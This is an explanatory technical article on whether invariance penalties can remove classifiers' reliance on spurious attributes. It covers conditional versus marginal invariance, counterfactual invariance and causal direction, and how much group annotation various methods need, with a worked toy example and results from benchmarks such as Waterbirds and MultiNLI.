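# Can invariance penalties remove a model's reliance on spurious attributes without group labels?

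## What does it mean to rely on a spurious attribute, and what counts as having no group labels?

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. A spurious attribute is a property of the input whose association with the label can change between training and use. For example, photographs of ducks usually include water, so a classifier that sorts waterbirds from landbirds can score well by detecting water, but it will then fail on a duck standing in a field. Detecting water is a shortcut, a prediction rule that works in training because it exploits a spurious attribute. The bird's shape is a core feature, a part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same when the spurious association changes.

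One remedy is an invariance penalty, an extra term in the training objective that grows as the model's output or internal representation varies with the attribute. Computing this term directly requires the attribute of every training example, which most datasets don't include. Whether a penalty can still work depends on which kind of invariance it enforces and how much annotation a supposedly label-free method still uses.

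### Why ordinary training finds shortcuts

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training set. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives several reasons why this leads to shortcuts. Images and labels alone do not specify how to solve the task, so any rule that reproduces the labels counts as a solution. Among these rules, ERM tends to find the one that is easiest to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias. When the core feature is noisier than the spurious attribute, the shortcut also predicts the training labels better, and more data from the same source would not help with this.

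Large networks can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut without learning the core feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image and text models to almost perfect training accuracy, with at least 99.9% even on the kinds of example where the shortcut fails. But on new bird photographs of the worst-affected kind, accuracy was only 60.0%.

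The survey also points out that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats in the same images, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the spurious one. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between ducks and water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

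### A running example

In a small artificial example, the label Y is 0 or 1 equally often. Each input has two binary features: a core feature C, which matches Y in 80% of examples, and a spurious attribute Z, which matches Y in 90%. C and Z are independent given Y.

When C and Z agree, they predict the same label. Suppose instead that C = 1 and Z = 0. If the true label is 1, the core feature is right and the attribute is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the true label is 0, the reverse holds, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Label 0 is more than twice as likely, so the most accurate rule in training always follows Z, and a model can learn this shortcut without any failure of optimisation.

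| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy if Z agrees with Y only 10% of the time | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict Z | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Predict C | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A group is the set of examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so there are four groups here. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Predicting Z is always right in the two groups where the attribute matches the label and always wrong in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Predicting C is right 80% of the time in every group, so its worst-group accuracy is 80%.

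The reversal in the table is an extreme correlation shift. Such a shift changes how often each attribute value occurs within each class but leaves class frequencies and the inputs within each group unchanged. Accuracy after the shift is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst of them. That makes worst-group accuracy a natural measure of reliance on the attribute. In this example, making the model robust to the shift lowers training accuracy by ten points.

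### Three kinds of invariance

Conditional invariance means that the output or representation is independent of the spurious attribute among examples with the same label. The core rule satisfies this because, whether Z is 0 or 1, it outputs 1 for 80% of examples with Y = 1 and 20% of examples with Y = 0.

Marginal invariance requires the output to be independent of Z over all examples together, and the core rule does not meet this requirement. Of the examples with Z = 1, 90% have label 1, so the rule outputs 1 for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of them. For examples with Z = 0, the figure is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%. The rule never reads Z, and its output varies with Z only because the label does. A rule that reads C alone could reach marginal invariance only by outputting 1 equally often for both values of C, which would lower its accuracy to 50%. A marginal penalty can therefore push a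 model away from the core rule, which is the one we want it to learn.

Predictive invariance requires the distribution of the label given the representation to be the same in every environment. Environments are subsets of the data, such as one hospital's records, that differ in the strength of the spurious association. Suppose Z agrees with the label 90% of the time in one hospital and 70% in another. Among cases with Z = 1, the label is 1 in 90% at the first hospital and 70% at the second, so a representation that consists of Z does not meet the requirement. Among cases with C = 1, the label is 1 in 80% at both hospitals, and C meets the requirement.

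That result depends on the hospitals having equally many cases of each label. If only a fifth of the cases in one hospital had label 1, then only half of its cases with C = 1 would have label 1. The core feature would then violate predictive invariance but still satisfy conditional invariance, simply because the hospitals differ in how common the disease is.

A model that gives the same output for every input satisfies both conditional and marginal invariance. An invariance term can therefore only supplement the ordinary loss, and somebody has to choose its weight.

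### Four test sets

Most of the experimental evidence comes from four datasets. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting cut-out photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of the training images. CelebA consists of celebrity faces, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" in the second sentence often accompany contradiction because of how crowdworkers wrote the examples. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity.

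The sizes in the table come from the 12-dataset benchmark in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The ERM accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021).

| Test set | Training examples | Smallest group | ERM, average accuracy | ERM, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 | 95.6% | 47.2% |
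| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| CivilComments | 148,304 | 1,003 | 92.6% | 57.4% |

Waterbirds is closest to the running example. ERM is much less accurate in the two groups where background and bird disagree (72.6% and 73.3%) than in the two where they agree (96.3% and 99.3%). In CelebA, a classifier that used only gender would get both blond men and women without blond hair wrong, but ERM's accuracy is low only for blond men (47.2%, compared with 95.1% for women without blond hair). Only 15% of training images show blond hair, so the rarity of that class probably explains some of the low accuracy for blond men.

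The two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, fit the textbook case even less well. Yang and colleagues sorted their datasets by the kinds of shift each contains, and marked only two of these four, Waterbirds and CelebA, as cases of spurious correlation. They marked MultiNLI for attribute imbalance, meaning that some attribute values are rare, and CivilComments for imbalance of both attributes and classes. CivilComments also has 16 groups, a toxic and a non-toxic one for each of eight identities, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that set this metric, found much the same gap for ERM as Liu and colleagues did, with 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst group. But Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well on CivilComments as training on recorded groups. An improvement on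 CivilComments is therefore weak evidence that a method has removed a shortcut.

Even the ERM baseline depends heavily on the training settings. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% after long training, 21.3% with a strong penalty on the size of the weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed above 93% in all three cases. Choosing these settings well takes information about the groups.

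### How much annotation a method uses

Group labels identify each example's spurious attribute, and therefore its group. What counts as working without group labels varies widely between papers.

| Level of supervision | What the method receives |
|---|---|
| Attribute recorded in training | The spurious attribute of every training example |
| Environment labels only | The source of each example, such as the hospital, but not the attribute |
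| Group labels in validation only | Groups for a held-out sample used to choose settings |
| Inferred groups | Groups or environments guessed by an algorithm |
| No annotation at any stage | Inputs and labels, for training and for choosing settings |

A penalty is straightforward to write down when the attribute is recorded. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) computes the mean representation of each group and penalises the classifier for depending on the difference in means between attribute values within a class. This is conditional invariance applied only to averages. Group-robust training, which reweights, resamples or optimises over groups to raise worst-group accuracy, can use the same annotations.

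Environment labels are often easier to obtain, because records usually include their source. They also give the method less information, because a hospital's name does not identify which mark on the scan is the shortcut. *WILDS* tests two penalties that use environment labels. CORAL penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the features, so it applies the idea of marginal invariance to environments instead of attribute values. Invariant risk minimisation aims at predictive invariance.

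Most of the confusion comes from the validation set, a held-out sample on which researchers compare settings such as the learning rate, the length of training or the weight of a penalty. Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, first trains a model by ERM and then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. JTT uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues choose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. When they use average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy falls from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both lower figures are below those of plain ERM with group-tuned settings. Learning from Failure, an earlier method that also trains a pair of models, drops further, from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds and from 77.2% to 24.4% on CelebA.

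Fairly few labels are enough for this purpose. JTT kept its accuracy with 119 labelled validation images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA, though its Waterbirds accuracy fell to 76.0% when Liu and colleagues halved the sample again. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that accuracy over groups became unreliable for choosing the best model when the validation set had very few minority examples. The work of annotation may be a smaller obstacle than knowing which groups to label, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, someone has to be aware of the spurious correlation before they can define the groups.

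Many methods whose users say they need no group labels belong at this level, but authors disagree on where to draw the lines. DFR retrains only the last layer of a network, using group-labelled validation data. *SAGE* (2026) therefore places it among methods with labels in both training and validation, while *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) counts it as supervised by validation groups only. The latter paper also places methods that infer groups in different tiers, with EIIL, which infers them from the errors of an ERM model, in the validation-supervised tier and GEORGE, which infers them by clustering, in the unsupervised one.

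Work that uses no group labels at any stage is less common. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) proposes a way to both train and validate under this restriction, and Yang and colleagues made it the main setting of their benchmark. They found that choosing models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, worked surprisingly well and needed only class labels. Compared with choosing by the test groups themselves, this rule lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across six datasets, while choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. On CelebA, the drops were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

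The running example suggests a limit to this finding. The shortcut scores 90% in both classes and the core rule 80%, so worst-class accuracy would select the shortcut. The criterion can help when the neglected group belongs to a neglected class, as blond men do in CelebA, but not when the classes are balanced.

A validation set can also carry information about groups without having group labels. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, and they warn that a typical application would not have such a set. If the running example had a validation set like this, the shortcut would score 50% on it and the core rule 80%, so choosing by average accuracy would select the core rule. *NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) finds and suppresses units whose activity accompanies errors, without using group labels at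 any point. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 78.0% when it uses the training data to find those units and 92.2% when it uses the validation data. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised training examples. The balanced backgrounds could explain part of the gain on Waterbirds, but the gain is even larger on CelebA, from 58.5% to 83.1%, where the validation set was not rebalanced.

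## When does independence from the attribute, given the label, protect a model?

A correlation shift cannot change the accuracy of a model that satisfies conditional invariance. The proof takes a few lines and uses no causal assumptions. Those assumptions matter for judging whether the changes a model will encounter are correlation shifts, and whether a conditional or a marginal penalty suits the data.

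### The guarantee and its proof

Let P be the joint distribution of the input X, the label Y and the spurious attribute Z in training, and let Q be their joint distribution in use. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a correlation shift by two conditions, Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z), so only Q(Z | Y) can change. The paper proves that a predictor f has the same risk (expected loss) under every correlation shift if it satisfies conditional invariance, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

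To see why, let r(y, z) be the expected loss of f in the group with label y and attribute value z. The inputs within groups do not change, so r(y, z) is the same under P and Q. The risk under Q is therefore

Σ_y P(y) Σ_z Q(z | y) r(y, z).

The loss on an example depends only on the output f(X) and the label. Under conditional invariance, the distribution of f(X) within a class does not vary with z, so r(y, z) reduces to r(y). Because the probabilities Q(z | y) sum to 1, the inner sum equals r(y). The risk is then Σ_y P(y) r(y), which does not depend on Q.

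By the same argument, the joint distribution of output and label stays the same across correlation shifts. The proportion of each label among examples with a given output therefore stays the same, so conditional invariance implies predictive invariance under these shifts.

In the running example, C matches the label 80% of the time and Z matches it 90% of the time. If Z matches the label in a proportion q of cases after the shift, the core rule's accuracy is still 0.8q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8, while the shortcut's accuracy is q.

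The effect on probabilities is just as large. A model that uses both features well would give label 1 a probability of 0.72/0.74 = 97% when C and Z are both 1. If Z then agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the true probability for these inputs is 0.08/0.26 = 31%. A model that uses C alone gives label 1 a probability of 80% when C = 1, which is correct before and after the shift.

With two classes, the converse also holds for accuracy. If accuracy is the same under every correlation shift, it must be equal across the groups within each class, because otherwise changing the groups' proportions would change overall accuracy. With only two possible outputs, equal accuracy within a class means that the model outputs 1 equally often for each attribute value in that class. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, show a more general near-equivalence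 for anti-causal data, in which the label causes the input. Conditional invariance implies stable risk, and algorithms that produce accurate models with stable risk also produce models that approximately satisfy conditional invariance.

A model's risk can be stable across shifts and still be high. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026) note in *DISCO* that a constant predictor is also stable. In the running example, a constant predictor is 50% accurate under every shift, and no rule that satisfies conditional invariance is right more than 80% of the time in training. Minimising the ordinary loss under this constraint therefore leads to the core rule.

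In practice, a penalty achieves only approximate independence. For this case, Yi and colleagues bound the change in risk by the conditional spurious variation, which measures how much the average loss varies with the attribute within each class.

### Counterfactual invariance

A common way to look for shortcuts is to edit an irrelevant part of an input and see whether the prediction changes. For example, one might replace the comedy actor Adam Sandler with the romance actor Hugh Grant in a film review and check whether the predicted star rating changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) turns this test into a definition. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, with probability one, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values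 z and z′.

This is a demand on individual inputs, and nobody can check it directly, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a consequence that ordinary data can reveal. They divide the input into three parts according to what causes what:

- The attribute-free part, which the attribute does not influence, such as the shape of a bird in a photograph.
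- The part with no causal connection to the label, such as the trees or waves behind the bird.
- The entangled part, which has causal connections to both, such as the bird's reflection in the water.

A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the attribute-free part of the input. This holds even if nobody knows which pixels or words belong to which part. In the running example, C is the attribute-free part, Z has no causal connection to the label, and there is no entangled part. Any statistical relation between the attribute-free part and Z carries over to every counterfactually invariant predictor, and this relation depends on how the data arose.

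### Why the causal direction decides the penalty

Film ratings are anti-causal data, since the reviewer's opinion of the film shapes the words of the review. Suppose fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films. Genre and praise are then correlated across all reviews, but only because both are correlated with the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, genre is independent of the attribute-free part of the text. A counterfactually invariant predictor is therefore independent of the genre Z given the rating Y, so the conditional penalty is the right one.

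The opposite case is causal-direction data, in which the input causes the label. Suppose a model predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote it helpful, and the spurious attribute is whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading the review, so the text causes the label. Veitch and colleagues imagine that book reviewers tend to be more positive, and that book buyers are also more likely to vote reviews helpful. The type of product is then a confounder, a common cause of the attribute and the label.

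Writing quality could belong to the attribute-free part here. Across all reviews, it is unrelated to whether a review is positive, so a predictor that uses it satisfies marginal invariance. But the two are related among helpful reviews. A badly written review that readers still found helpful is probably about a book, and so probably positive. A conditional penalty would penalize this connection as if it were reliance on the attribute, and so reduce the model's use of writing quality.

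Selection can also create a spurious association when an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both its label and its attribute. If a dataset keeps every positive review but drops most negative reviews that nobody found helpful, the remaining negative reviews will be better written on average. Marginal invariance then fails for a predictor that uses writing quality.

Conditional invariance holds in this case only if the association is what Veitch and colleagues call purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once the attribute-free part and Z are known. The condition would fail if enthusiastic reviewers wrote longer, more detailed reviews and readers found them more helpful because of that length and detail.

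| How the data arose | What a counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, with confounding or selection | Conditional invariance | Conditional |
| Causal direction, with confounding but no selection | Marginal invariance | Marginal |
| Causal direction, with selection but no confounding, purely spurious | Conditional invariance | Conditional |

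The theorem behind this table gives no such condition for causal-direction data with both confounding and selection. It also connects to research on fairness, where Z is a protected attribute such as sex, conditional invariance is called equalised odds, and marginal invariance is called demographic parity. The two are generally incompatible, so adding both penalties to be safe is not a solution.

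The theorem of Yi and colleagues does not refer to causal direction, but it is consistent with the table. In anti-causal data, a confounder of Y and Z affects the input only through them, so the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same when the confounder becomes more or less common. In the example of helpful reviews, if fewer reviews are about books, the positive and helpful reviews become better written on average, because fewer of them owe their votes to generous book buyers. Q(X | Y, Z) then differs from P(X | Y, Z), so the change is not a correlation shift.

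Veitch and colleagues also prove a result about how predictors perform after shifts that change the confounding or the selection but leave the causal relations and the class frequencies alone. For anti-causal data, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training also has the lowest risk among such predictors after any of these shifts. For causal-direction data, the result also requires the association to be purely spurious and, if there is confounding, the confounder and the attribute-free part to have additive effects on the label. The effects would not be additive if, for example, good writing earned votes for reviews of clothing but not for reviews of books, and the relation that a model learned would then change with the mix of products.

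The best counterfactually invariant predictor is not always the best predictor. Suppose the input is a single feature that equals 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. This feature is entangled, so a counterfactually invariant predictor has to give a constant output. But whenever the feature is 1, the label is also 1 under every shift, so a model that uses the feature always does better.

When the association is purely spurious and the training data have enough overlap, this problem disappears, and the counterfactually invariant predictor also has the best worst-case risk. In the running example, if Z agrees with the label half the time, it carries no information about the label, so no rule can be right more than 80% of the time. The core rule is right 80% of the time even in its worst case, so no rule has a better worst case.

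### Independence does not settle individual predictions

The independence in the table is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Suppose the running example had two core features, C₁ and C₂, each matching the label 80% of the time and independent of each other and of Z given the label. A model that outputs C₁ when Z = 1 and C₂ when Z = 0 would be right 80% of the time in every group, so it would satisfy conditional invariance and keep its accuracy under every correlation shift. But changing Z would change its output whenever C₁ and C₂ disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of examples.

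*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of independences implies any bound on how often a prediction stays the same when the attribute changes, even for a binary output. It therefore advises against inferring counterfactual invariance from conditional independence alone. Veitch and colleagues add that independence can mislead when some attribute values never occur in training, or when the causal diagram omits a common cause of Z and the input.

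Independence from the attribute, given the label, is enough for stable accuracy under correlation shift. But no invariance penalty of this kind can guarantee that each person's prediction would stay the same if their sex were different.

### Experiments on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested whether the penalties nevertheless reduce sensitivity to edits. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based measure of the distance between two distributions, estimated from samples. The marginal version compares the outputs for Z = 0 and Z = 1 over all examples, and the conditional version compares them within each class. Both versions use the recorded attribute of every training example.

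In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, labelled by whether the score was positive or negative. They assigned each review a random value of Z, which determined which of two meaningless suffixes they added to very common words such as "the". They then resampled the reviews so that Z matched the label in only 30% of cases and therefore usually indicated the opposite label. These data are anti-causal. Because the researchers had added the suffixes themselves, they could swap them to produce true counterfactual pairs.

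With the conditional penalty, the predicted label changed in as few as 1.4% of the edited reviews, with little effect on accuracy. The lowest rate with the marginal penalty was 2.8%. The difference in accuracy matters more than the difference between these rates, because the marginal penalty made predictions stable only at settings where accuracy on ordinary test data was very low.

In a second experiment, the attribute was the star rating, a stand-in for the sentiment of the text. In the anti-causal task, the label was whether the product was tagged "Clothing". In the causal-direction task, the label was whether readers found the review helpful, and the researchers created confounding by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In both tasks, models with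 a lower matching MMD were less sensitive to the swaps. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without a penalty.

The running example suggests how a penalty can backfire this way. The core rule violates marginal invariance because it outputs 1 more often when Z = 1. A model can remove this difference by using Z to compensate. One of the most accurate rules with marginal invariance outputs 1 only when C = 1. In that case, it always outputs 1 if Z = 0 but does so only 35% of the time if Z = 1. It outputs 1 for 26% of examples at either value of Z, but it is right only 57% of the time in training. It also depends directly on Z, the attribute whose influence the penalty was meant to remove.

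The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy under shift. Veitch and colleagues trained each model on reviews in which the attribute matched the label 30% of the time, then tested it at other levels of agreement. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as agreement rose, and on the causal-direction task it was worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with a low matching MMD lost less accuracy under shift but were somewhat less accurate at the training level.

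MultiNLI is a less artificial test, because nobody constructed its spurious association on purpose. Annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the label causes the text and the conditional penalty should match this causal structure. That penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and slightly lowered overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training. With too much weight on the penalty, the model gave the same answer to every input, and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

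The gain on MultiNLI has not been easy to reproduce. Kavak and colleagues used a smaller language model and measured a worst-group accuracy of 62.7% with conditional MMD, compared with 61.6% with ordinary training. Their own estimator of the same conditional dependence reached 76.0%. The estimator used to enforce independence can therefore matter as much as the type of independence chosen.

### Confounders, colliders and mediators in one model

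The anti-causal case of Veitch and colleagues allows Z and Y to be associated through confounding or selection, but it has no causal path that runs from the label through the attribute to the input. Kavak and colleagues include such paths in what they call the standard anti-causal model. In this model the label causes the input, and other variables can create shortcuts between them in several ways:

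- A confounder influences both the label and the input. Age, for example, affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease and also changes brain scans.
- A collider is a common effect of two variables, and it creates an association when the data collection selects on it. In a dataset of hospital patients, a disease can become associated with an unrelated risk factor, because either one can bring a person to hospital.
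- A mediator lies on a path from the label to the input. A disease may lead doctors to insert a drain, for example, and the drain then shows on the scan.

Kavak and colleagues start from the difference P(ŷ | y₁) − P(ŷ | y₀), which compares how often the model outputs ŷ in two classes. They split it into a stable effect, an indirect effect through mediators, and a spurious effect through confounders and colliders. They call a model causally stable if the indirect and spurious effects are both zero. They prove that a model is causally stable if its output is independent of the mediators, confounders and colliders given the label.

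The proof for the spurious effect is short. Let b range over the values of the confounders and of the variables on paths that selection has opened. The spurious effect equals

Σ_b P(ŷ | y₁, b) [P(b | y₀) − P(b | y₁)].

Under conditional invariance, P(ŷ | y₁, b) is the same for every b, so it factors out of the sum. P(b | y₀) and P(b | y₁) each sum to 1 over b, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0. A similar sum over the mediators shows that the indirect effect is zero.

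If Z is a confounder in the running example, the core rule outputs 1 for 80% of one class and 20% of the other, a difference of 0.6 that is entirely stable. The shortcut has a larger difference, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but it is entirely spurious.

Because one penalty covers all these cases, its user does not have to work out which kind of variable produced the association. But some mediators carry reliable information about the label, and Kavak and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the penalty. Identifying them requires knowledge of the subject that the data alone do not supply.

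They describe conditional independence as sufficient for causal stability, while Veitch and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. These claims are compatible because causal stability is the weaker property, concerning proportions of outputs rather than individual predictions. The model that switches between C₁ and C₂ is causally stable, even though changing Z changes 32% of its predictions.

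### What fails when an assumption breaks

All of these results depend on overlap, which means that every attribute value occurs with every label in the training data, however rarely. If Z matched the label in every training example, it would have only one value within each class, so every rule, including the shortcut, would be independent of Z given the label. The penalty on the shortcut would be zero, and minimizing the ordinary loss would favor it because it would be right 100% of the time instead of 80%. After a shift, its accuracy could fall to 0%. The proof fails in this case because the training data don't constrain the loss in groups that never occur.

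Kavak and colleagues note that in this situation no method can separate the attribute from the label without further guidance. Yi and colleagues assume at least one training example in every group and suggest using a generative model to create examples for empty groups. Veitch and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption for their worst-case result, that each attribute value occurs with at least two labels.

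One example per group is enough for the theory but of little use in practice. When some groups are a very small share of their class, the error in Yi and colleagues' estimate of how much the loss varies with the attribute shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, not the whole dataset's. The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so by this rule the error would be about nine times as large as the dataset's size suggests.

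Protection also requires the distribution of inputs within each group to stay the same. If the core feature matched the label in only 60% of cases at a new hospital, the core rule's accuracy would fall from 80% to 60%, even though its output would still be independent of Z given the label. Conditional invariance does not protect a model against new scanners, new bird species or changes in how people write.

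A coarse attribute can cause the same problem less visibly. If the annotations distinguish only water from land, a model can satisfy conditional invariance for these two values and still treat lakes and open sea differently. When the backgrounds in the waterbird pictures change from lakes to sea, the inputs within the group change even though the recorded attribute stays the same.

An unrecorded confounder is harder to notice, because the penalty can appear to work perfectly. Suppose the running example had a second, unrecorded spurious attribute V, which matches the label in 85% of training examples and is independent of C and Z given the label. A rule that follows V satisfies conditional invariance for Z and is more accurate in training than the core rule, so a model with a penalty on Z alone would learn it. The model's accuracy would stay at 85% if only the association between Z and the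 label changed, but would fall to 10% if V matched the label only 10% of the time.

Kavak and colleagues studied this case with simulated images of simple shapes. The task was to classify a shape as large or small, and its horizontal and vertical positions were both spurious attributes. Because they generated the images, they could move a shape and measure how much the prediction changed. Penalising both coordinates almost eliminated the model's sensitivity to position. Penalising only one reduced the sensitivity to both but did not eliminate it. They argue that penalising every recorded attribute is still the best available approximation, provided that the input contains no usable proxy for the missing confounder. If it does, other causal inference methods may recover the missing information.

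The assumption that class frequencies stay the same is the most likely to fail in ordinary use, since a disease may be much rarer in a screening programme than in a training set. Suppose a model satisfies conditional invariance and is right for 90% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones. Its accuracy is 80% if half the patients are sick, but falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% if a fifth are. No penalty on the attribute can prevent this drop.

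The core rule in the running example is equally accurate in both classes, so its accuracy stays at 80% however common each class is. But if only a tenth of cases had label 1, always predicting 0 would be right 90% of the time. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for anti-causal text classification with invariant risk minimisation. When class frequencies differ between environments, strictly requiring predictive invariance can prevent a classifier from adapting to them.

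If the new class frequencies are known, weighting each training example by Q(y)/P(y) restores the guarantee that a conditionally invariant model's weighted training risk equals its risk in use. If they are unknown, Yi and colleagues show that giving every class the same total weight minimises the worst possible mismatch. With two classes, however, the bound they prove for this choice is as wide as the range of the loss, so it guarantees nothing about performance at any particular class frequency.

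## How is the penalty computed when the attribute is recorded, and how well does it work?

If every training example comes with its attribute, a developer can add a conditional penalty to the ordinary loss and minimise

average prediction loss + λ × D(f(X), Z | Y).

Here f(X) is the model's output or internal representation. D measures how strongly f(X) depends on the attribute Z among examples with the same label, and it is zero under conditional invariance. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the penalty uses Z, and only during training, so new cases don't need a recorded attribute.

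The methods below differ mainly in their choice of D. The representation changes with every training step, so D has to be quick enough to recompute each time.

### Nearly empty cells

Neural networks train on small random batches. A conditional penalty compares attribute values within each class in a batch, so each batch needs examples from every group. A random batch of 64 Waterbirds images contains 0.75 images from the smallest group on average, and about 47% of such batches contain none. A batch of 256 contains only three on average.

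Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* that measuring conditional dependence takes large samples, and that a batch is often too small for a reliable estimate. If the label is continuous, such as a patient's age, the batch may contain no two examples with the same label. A marginal penalty avoids this problem because it does not divide the batch by label.

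### MMD within each class

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of outputs using a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. If a and a′ are random outputs from the first set, and b and b′ from the second, then

MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b).

This is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The conditional penalty computes it between examples with different attribute values within each class and adds up the results.

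In the running example, let k be 1 when two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Among examples with Y = 1, the core rule outputs 1 in 80% of cases at either value of Z. Two random outputs therefore match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whether their examples have the same value of Z or different values. The conditional MMD² is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.

Across all examples, the core rule outputs 1 for 74% of cases with Z = 1 and 26% of cases with Z = 0. Two outputs from cases with the same Z match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.615, and two from cases with different Z match with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.385. The marginal MMD² is therefore 2 × 0.615 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.46.

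| Rule | Conditional MMD², each class | Marginal MMD² | Marginal MMD² after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict C | 0 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Predict Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cells with very few examples can distort the penalty estimate. Suppose a batch has many examples with Y = 1 and Z = 1 but only one with Y = 1 and Z = 0. If the estimator compares each example with itself as well as with the others, the average similarity within the second cell is 1 instead of 0.68. The core rule's average penalty is then 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.32, although its true value is zero. With n examples in the small cell, the error is 0.32/n. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes this bias but requires at least two examples in the cell.

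Real outputs are usually probabilities or vectors, so most implementations use a kernel that declines smoothly with distance. The kernel's bandwidth determines how quickly it declines and must be chosen in addition to λ.

### Reweighting until label and attribute are independent

The last column of the table comes from a method that Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They give each training example the weight

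u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z),

and use these weights in both the prediction loss and a marginal MMD penalty. In the running example, the weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 when the attribute agrees with the label and 0.25/0.05 = 5 when it disagrees. Each of the four groups then has a quarter of the total weight, and Z carries no information about Y.

The weights remove the conflict between the two kinds of invariance. The distribution of outputs at a given attribute value is

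P(f | z) = Σ_y P(f | y, z) P(y | z).

Conditional invariance makes P(f | y, z) equal to P(f | y), and reweighting makes P(y | z) equal to P(y). Summing the product of the two over y gives P(f | z) = P(f), so every model with conditional invariance also has marginal invariance after reweighting. Without the weights, P(y | z) changes with z, which is why the core rule had a marginal MMD² of 0.46.

The converse does not hold. A rule that outputs 1 whenever C and Z are equal satisfies marginal invariance in the reweighted data, because it outputs 1 half the time for either value of Z. But within the class Y = 1, it outputs 1 for 80% of examples with Z = 1 and 20% of those with Z = 0. The rule is right only half the time in the reweighted data, so the prediction loss would discourage a model from learning it.

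Makar and colleagues study anti-causal data with a binary label and attribute. They assume overlap and that the core features can be recovered from the input. Under these assumptions, the most accurate predictor in the reweighted distribution uses only the core features, so reweighting alone would be enough with unlimited data.

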